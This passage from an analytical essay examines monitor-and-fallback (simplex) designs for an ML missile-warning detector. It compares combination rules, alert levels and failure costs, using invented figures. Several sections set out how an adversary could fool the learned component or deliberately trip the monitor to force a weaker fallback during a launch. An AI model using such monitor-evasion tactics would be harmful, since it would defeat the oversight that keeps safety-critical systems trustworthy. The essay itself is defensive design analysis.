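| "Attack" | False warning | Officials must start deciding at once, perhaps for nothing |
| The older detector's answer | Both of the older detector's errors, especially missing faint missiles | None for bright missiles, possibly several minutes for faint ones |
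| "Unknown", passed to people | Either, depending on what they conclude | People use up part of the time that remains |

A fallback that reports "no attack" by default is dangerous because nothing prompts anyone to check. If an intercontinental missile were launched, officials would lose the 10 to 15 minutes of extra warning that satellites provide before radar can detect it.

Reporting "attack" by default would soon make the system useless. The monitor in the earlier example tripped needlessly about 315 times a year, so the system would issue almost one false warning a day.

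NORAD's line-test messages once reported zero missiles, so the same message meant both "the line works" and "no attack". After the false alarms of June 1980, Hart and Goldwater report, NORAD gave the test message a separate format that described only the state of the communications. A warning system with a fallback needs the same separation, so its display should show which detector is in use as well as what that detector has found.

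This matters most when the system falls back on the older, simple detector. Suppose that detector finds 60 percent of faint missiles and the learned component finds 90 percent. These figures, and the others below that describe the two detectors, are invented. The fallback then raises the chance of missing a faint missile from 10 percent to 40 percent, and an officer who doesn't know about the handover will trust the lack of an alarm too much.

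Reporting the older detector's answer still fits the 2011 instruction best. For the parts of the system that must work throughout a nuclear war, the instruction allows "predictable and graceful performance degradation". A detector with a known lower sensitivity fits that description fairly well.

A fallback helps only if it replaces the part that failed. After the second false alarm of June 1980, NORAD switched to a standby computer called the mission essential backup unit. But the faulty chip was in the separate equipment that assembled messages, so replacing only the computer that analyzed the data would not have fixed the problem.

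### What "unknown" costs

Machine learning research often treats a refusal to answer as the safe choice. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, argue that in many safety-critical applications a classifier does less harm by abstaining on a manipulated input than by answering wrongly. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) argues that abstaining also does harm in some applications, so it penalizes each refusal according to how much the adversary has changed the input.

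In missile warning, the cost depends mainly on what people can do with the time left. Let G be the expected cost of the best guess the system could make by itself, r the probability that people settle the question in time, and d the cost of the time they use. If they fail, they have to make the same guess. The expected cost of "unknown" is then

d + (1 − r)G

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an attack is real, and that a missed attack and a false warning each carry a loss of 100 units. Guessing "no attack" has an expected loss of 30 and guessing "attack" has an expected loss of 70, so G, the expected loss of the better guess, is 30. If the delay adds a loss of 3 and people have an 80 percent chance of settling the question, reporting "unknown" has an expected loss of 9, which is much better than guessing. If their chance is only 5 percent, the expected loss is 31.5, which is slightly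 worse than guessing.

A lack of time or data could make r small. In a fictional scenario that Falcone and colleagues built from open sources, a sergeant at Buckley has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. He used to check alerts against the raw sensor data, but new machine-learning tools have made those data inaccessible to him. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, likewise fears that operators will have too little time or information to challenge a neural network's answer. An "unknown" is therefore of little use unless it comes with the measurements in a form that a person can check.

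The share of the available time that a check uses also depends on the type of missile. Falcone and colleagues allow 25 minutes for detection, assessment, communication and a decision about an intercontinental attack, so a two-minute check uses 8 percent of the time. If radar first confirms a submarine-launched missile seven minutes before impact, only two minutes remain before the deadline, and the same check uses all of them. Officials who reach the deadline without an answer and do nothing have still chosen not to launch.

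### What the two detectors can gain together

The main objection to the fallback is that it only restores the performance that the learned component was meant to exceed. In most machines this would be a minor drawback. A drone that flies badly on its safety controller, for example, has still avoided a crash, and *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes one such controller as limited in performance but robust because it is simple.

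Control engineers also give the fallback more power to act than the component it replaces. In the phone network that Al-Eryani models, for example, the fallback must be able to shift more traffic than the learned component so that it can undo what that component has done. In a warning system, the fallback is a simple detector that is worse at detecting faint missiles than the learned component, so it cannot recover the ones it misses.

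Designers might try to avoid this by running both detectors all the time and combining their outputs. Of 1,000 faint missiles, for example, the simple detector might find 600 and the learned component 900.

If both detectors must agree, the system finds at most the 600 missiles that the simple detector finds. It finds at least 500, because the two detectors together miss at most 400 + 100. If their misses are independent, it finds 540. Adding a better detector therefore doesn't help the system find more faint missiles, and probably makes it find fewer.

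The benefit of this rule is fewer false reports. Suppose 100,000 faint, harmless heat sources appear each year, and the simple detector mistakes 20 of them for missiles and the learned component 10. Requiring both to agree leaves at most 10 false reports. There would be almost none if the errors were independent, but the same unusual fire may well confuse both detectors.

If a report from either detector is enough to raise a warning, the system finds at least 900 missiles, or 960 if the misses are independent, and makes between 20 and 30 false reports. This rule keeps all of the new capability, but an adversary who deceives the learned component can still raise a false warning even if the simple detector reports nothing.

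### Letting the learned component decide only the middle cases

A third rule gives each detector the cases that suit it. Let *s* be the simple detector's score for a heat source, and *t* the threshold above which it would report a missile if it worked alone. Designers choose a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b* on either side of *t*:

- If *s* is at least *b*, the system reports a missile.
- If *s* is at most *a*, it reports nothing.
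- In between, the learned component decides.

Suppose the learned component finds 90 percent of the missiles in every part of the middle band. The 1,000 faint missiles might then divide as follows:

| Simple detector's score | Missiles | Found by the simple detector alone | Found under the middle-band rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* or above | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| From *t* to *b* | 150 | 150 | 135 |
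| From *a* to *t* | 250 | 0 | 225 |
| *a* or below | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **600** | **810** |

The rule keeps 210 of the 300 extra missiles that the learned component would find by itself. It misses the faintest 150, including 135 that the learned component would have found, because it rejects them on the simple detector's low score without using the learned component's output.

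Deceiving the learned component affects only sources in the same band. An adversary who stops it from reporting missiles can hide the 400 in the band but not the 450 above it. For false reports, suppose that 5 of the harmless sources score above *b* and 1,000 fall in the band, where the learned component normally misjudges 6.

| Rule | Missiles found | False reports a year | Missiles found if an adversary silences the learned component | False reports if an adversary makes it report everything |
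|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple detector alone | 600 | 20 | 600 | 20 |
| Learned component alone | 900 | 10 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Both must agree | 500 to 600 | 0 to 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Either is enough | 900 to 1,000 | 20 to 30 | 600 | 100,000 |
| Middle band | 810 | 11 | 450 | 1,005 |

If an adversary stops the learned component from reporting missiles, two of the three combined rules detect fewer missiles than the simple detector would alone. The rule that requires both detectors to agree detects none. The middle-band rule can detect as few as 450, because it lets the learned component overrule the simple detector on the 150 missiles between *t* and *b*.

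Designers can stop the learned component from rejecting the simple detector's reports by setting *b* equal to *t*. The system then reports everything the simple detector would have reported, plus anything the learned component adds. It finds 825 missiles normally and never fewer than 600, but it also passes on all 20 of the simple detector's false reports. Setting *a* equal to *t* instead lets the learned component reject reports but not add any, which protects against false warnings but loses the gain in detecting faint missiles.

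The other two rules are special cases of the middle-band rule. If *b* equals *t* and there is no lower limit, it becomes "either is enough". If *a* equals *t* and there is no upper limit, it becomes "both must agree". In setting the limits, designers choose how far the learned component may depart from the simple detector, and in which direction.

They could also send the middle band to people. Laidlaw and Feizi test a similar idea on a single classifier, which abstains on every input within a fixed distance of its decision boundary. Widening that distance makes the classifier harder to fool but leaves more inputs without an answer. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that performance and robustness trade off in this way however the abstaining region is chosen. Its numerical experiment used images of handwritten digits, so it doesn't show how steep the tradeoff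 would be for infrared images.

A band limits which events the learned component can get wrong, but an adversary may be able to produce more events within it. The simple detector's rule is easy to predict, and someone who knows it could stage heat sources of intermediate brightness that the learned component would have to judge.

### The coverage rule and faint missiles

ASTM's coverage rule confines the learned component to conditions where a verified monitor and a verified fallback both work. If "safe" means that the system misses no missile, the simple detector is provably safe only for sources bright enough that it is certain to report them, and the learned component adds little for those sources. For fainter sources, the simple detector's answer depends on noise or is reliably wrong, so there is no verified fallback. Under that definition, the rule would forbid the learned component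 in the cases for which the Space Force might want it.

Designers could avoid this result by adopting a weaker definition of safety, promising only that the system will report whatever the older detector would have reported. Setting *b* equal to *t* guarantees this for every event, no matter what the learned component does. The system is then guaranteed to be no worse than before at finding missiles, but not to find the faint ones.

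The promise also does not cover false warnings. A monitor could limit these by, for instance, disengaging the learned component after five unconfirmed reports in an hour. This would stop a component that had begun to report every forest fire as a missile. But a real attack with 50 faint missiles would also exceed the limit, and the monitor would then disengage the only component able to detect most of them.

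### Speed, tracking and workload

Detecting faint missiles is only one reason to use a learned component. SciTec claims greater sensitivity, earlier detection and longer tracking, and those last two benefits could survive even if the simple detector had to confirm that a missile existed.

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports a 2025 debate in which Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that the time staff spend working out what is happening leaves less time for judgment. She wanted AI to speed this up by helping to recognize patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths. Messmer agrees that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

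How much time the learned component saves depends on whether the system needs it to agree with the simple rule before reporting a launch. Suppose the learned component recognizes a launch after three satellite images taken over 20 seconds, while the simple rule needs five images taken over 40 seconds. The system reports the launch 20 seconds sooner than the simple rule alone would if either detection is enough, but no sooner if both must agree. The larger time savings probably come after missiles are confirmed, when software calculates where they are going.

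A simplex architecture suits tracking better than detection. Once the simple detector has confirmed a missile, a monitor can check the learned component's track against physical limits on speed and acceleration, much as it would check an aircraft's. The monitor will miss errors that stay within those limits. Under the simple range formula used earlier, overstating the speed of a 5 km/s missile by 2 percent moves the predicted impact point about 100 km, which could be the distance between a missile base and a city.

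Paul Scharre, who led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued against Mineiro. There are no data from a nuclear war to train such a system on, and he expects AI to fail in new conditions. He also worries that people would stop checking a system that performs well in peacetime. The objection about training data applies to a learned tracker as well as a learned detector. It is weaker where the physics is well known, such as when a missile is coasting after its motor stops, and stronger where the system has to identify the type of missile.

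A command can also come to depend on the lower workload that the learned component brings. Suppose satellites pick up 1,000 harmless heat sources a day and the learned component dismisses all but 20. At two minutes each, one person can check those 20 in 40 minutes. If the monitor trips and the older software passes on all 1,000, a new one arrives every 86 seconds on average, and one person cannot keep up even without a break. A command that has reduced its staff because of the learned component may therefore be less capable on its fallback than it was years earlier with the same software.

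### Keeping unconfirmed detections at a lower alert level

The American system already has steps between silence and a full attack warning, as Hart and Goldwater describe for 1980:

1. In a missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts evaluate a detection.
2. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order first steps to protect the forces.
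3. A missile attack conference brings in all senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had ever convened one.

A detection that only the learned component has made could be limited to triggering the first step of the response. Officers would look at it, but they would not start aircraft engines or wake the president because of it. Bansal and colleagues use a similar graded response for cars, in which an obstacle in the next lane makes the car ease off the throttle instead of braking.

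Officers could probably absorb much of this. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine display conferences, about 12 a day. Under the middle-band rule, an adversary who made the learned component report everything would add about three a day. Officers would find these harder to absorb if each counted as a possible threat to North America, since they held only 69 conferences of that kind in the same six months.

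Limiting the alert level protects against false warnings, but it also reduces the value of a correct detection. Suppose the learned component alone detects a faint intercontinental missile 25 minutes before impact, and radar confirms it at 15 minutes. In those ten minutes the officers can prepare, warn the radar crews and look for more launches, but the president does not get the extra time to decide. If radar cannot confirm a launch in time, the alert might never go beyond the first step.

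### Improving the simple detector

The 30-point gap between the two detectors could narrow. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck, and their Synergistic Simplex is one attempt to improve that performance. In missile warning, engineers could study the faint launches that the learned component found and the simple detector missed, look for a common feature, and write a new fixed rule for it. If this raised the simple detector from 60 to 75 percent, the maximum detection rate under a "both must agree" rule would also rise to 75 percent, and a handover would lower detection by 15 points instead of 30.

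The improvement has limits. Satellites in 1980 recognized missiles partly by comparing infrared signatures with those of earlier Soviet launches, and a new rule would likewise describe missiles that somebody has already observed. Verifying the rule also takes time, and SciTec updates the learned component continuously, so the simple detector would usually be behind. A more sensitive detector would also pick up more harmless events. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them.

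If engineers built a verified detector as good as the learned one, they would have little reason to keep the learned one for detection.

### When an adversary chooses the moment

Averages make the fallback look almost harmless. If *f* is the share of time that the system spends on its fallback, it finds on average

90(1 − *f*) + 60*f* percent

of faint missiles. At 1 percent of the time, this is 89.7 percent. The average is the right measure if handovers happen by chance. It is the wrong one if an adversary can cause them, because the adversary needs the fallback in charge only while the missiles are launching. During those minutes the system finds 60 percent, however well it performs during the rest of the year.

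An adversary who can push a system to its trigger threshold can force a handover at will, as Al-Eryani showed for the phone network. In missile warning, this might take a few staged heat sources or corrupted images that the monitor is designed to detect. The deception can be obvious and still succeed, because its purpose is to be detected and trigger the handover.

The handover also only has to last while the missile's motor is burning, about three minutes in the earlier example. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines simplex with one condition for interrupting the advanced component and another for restarting it, and allows the system to switch any number of times. If the restart condition requires ten minutes of normal data, one disturbance can keep the advanced component off for the whole burn. A shorter wait would help against this tactic but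 might return control to a component that the adversary was still deceiving.

A detector has an advantage over an aircraft controller here because its data can be analyzed later. The ground system could store the images from the handover and have the learned component analyze them again afterward. Finding a missile five minutes late is much better than never finding it. The ground system could also keep the learned component running and send its results to a display marked as untrusted, at the lowest alert level. The component would then be disengaged only from the formal warning, and designers would have to make sure that officers did not act on the untrusted results as if they were formal warnings.

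The damage from a forced fallback depends on the size of the attack. If detections are independent, the chance that the older detector misses every one of *n* faint missiles is 0.4ⁿ, which is 40 percent for one missile, 6.4 percent for three, and about 0.01 percent for ten. With the learned component in use, the chance for three would have been 0.1 percent. A large attack would still trigger a warning, although the system might count 60 missiles out of 100 instead of 90. An attacker planning a small strike on leaders or command posts would gain the most from forcing a fallback. Assuming independence is optimistic, since missiles that are faint because they share a motor design or rise through the same cloud may all be missed together.

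Falcone and colleagues describe a related danger, in which an adversary combines a real strike with cyberattacks meant to create uncertainty, so that the president struggles to order a response. A monitor that trips minutes before the first faint detection would add to that uncertainty. Officers would be trying to find out why the system had switched to its less capable fallback while that fallback reported a few possible launches.

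A trip is some evidence that an adversary is at work. Suppose an adversary preparing an attack would trip the monitor in the last hour before it 90 percent of the time. If needless trips occur in one hour out of 1,000, a trip is 900 times as likely in that hour as in an ordinary one. With 315 needless trips a year, or about one every 28 hours, it is only about 25 times as likely. Because attacks are rare, neither ratio would justify a warning, but a ratio of 900 might justify calling in more staff and checking the radars more closely. An adversary could weaken this signal by tripping the monitor every few days for a year.

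Designers have some control over how easily the monitor trips. Al-Eryani compared a monitor that switched to the fallback as soon as the data left any doubt about the network's state with one that waited until a possible state was dangerous. Both kept the network safe, but the first stopped using the learned component at step 5, when the load was at most 23 percent of the limit, and the second at step 13. A third version, which used slightly old readings without projecting them forward, did not switch until step 18, two steps after the network had passed its limit.

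### Compared with having no fallback

Without a monitor and a fallback, an adversary cannot force a handover but can still try to stop the learned component from reporting missiles. If that attack succeeded, the system would miss every faint missile, compared with 40 percent of them after a forced handover. The better design depends on how hard each attack is to carry out.

Let *p* be the probability that the adversary can silence an unguarded learned component, and *q* the probability that the adversary can trip the monitor in a guarded system. Assume for now that the monitor notices whenever somebody silences the learned component. The expected share of faint missiles found is then

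- 90(1 − *p*) percent with no fallback
- 90 − 30*q* percent with a fallback, if tripping the monitor is the easier attack

The fallback is the better choice when *p* is greater than *q*/3. For example, if the adversary could trip the monitor in 60 percent of attempts, the guarded system would find 72 percent of faint missiles, and the unguarded one would do better only if the adversary's chance of silencing it were below 20 percent. Tripping a monitor is probably easier than fooling a learned component completely, but on these figures the system with the fallback finds fewer faint missiles only if tripping the monitor is more than three times as likely to succeed.

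The comparison favors the fallback by assuming that the monitor catches the adversary's false data. If the false data also pass the monitor's checks, no handover takes place and the system finds nothing under either design. The comparison also depends on the gap between the detectors. If the older detector found only 10 percent of faint missiles, the fallback would be better only when *p* exceeded eight-ninths of *q*.

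The system would do better to run the simple detector all the time, and let the learned component only add reports, than to switch between them. Tripping the monitor would then have the same effect as silencing the learned component, and neither could push detection below 60 percent. The learned component could still raise false warnings, so officers would have to hold its reports at the lowest alert level until radar or another independent sensor confirmed them. For a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast, confirmation might come with only three minutes left.
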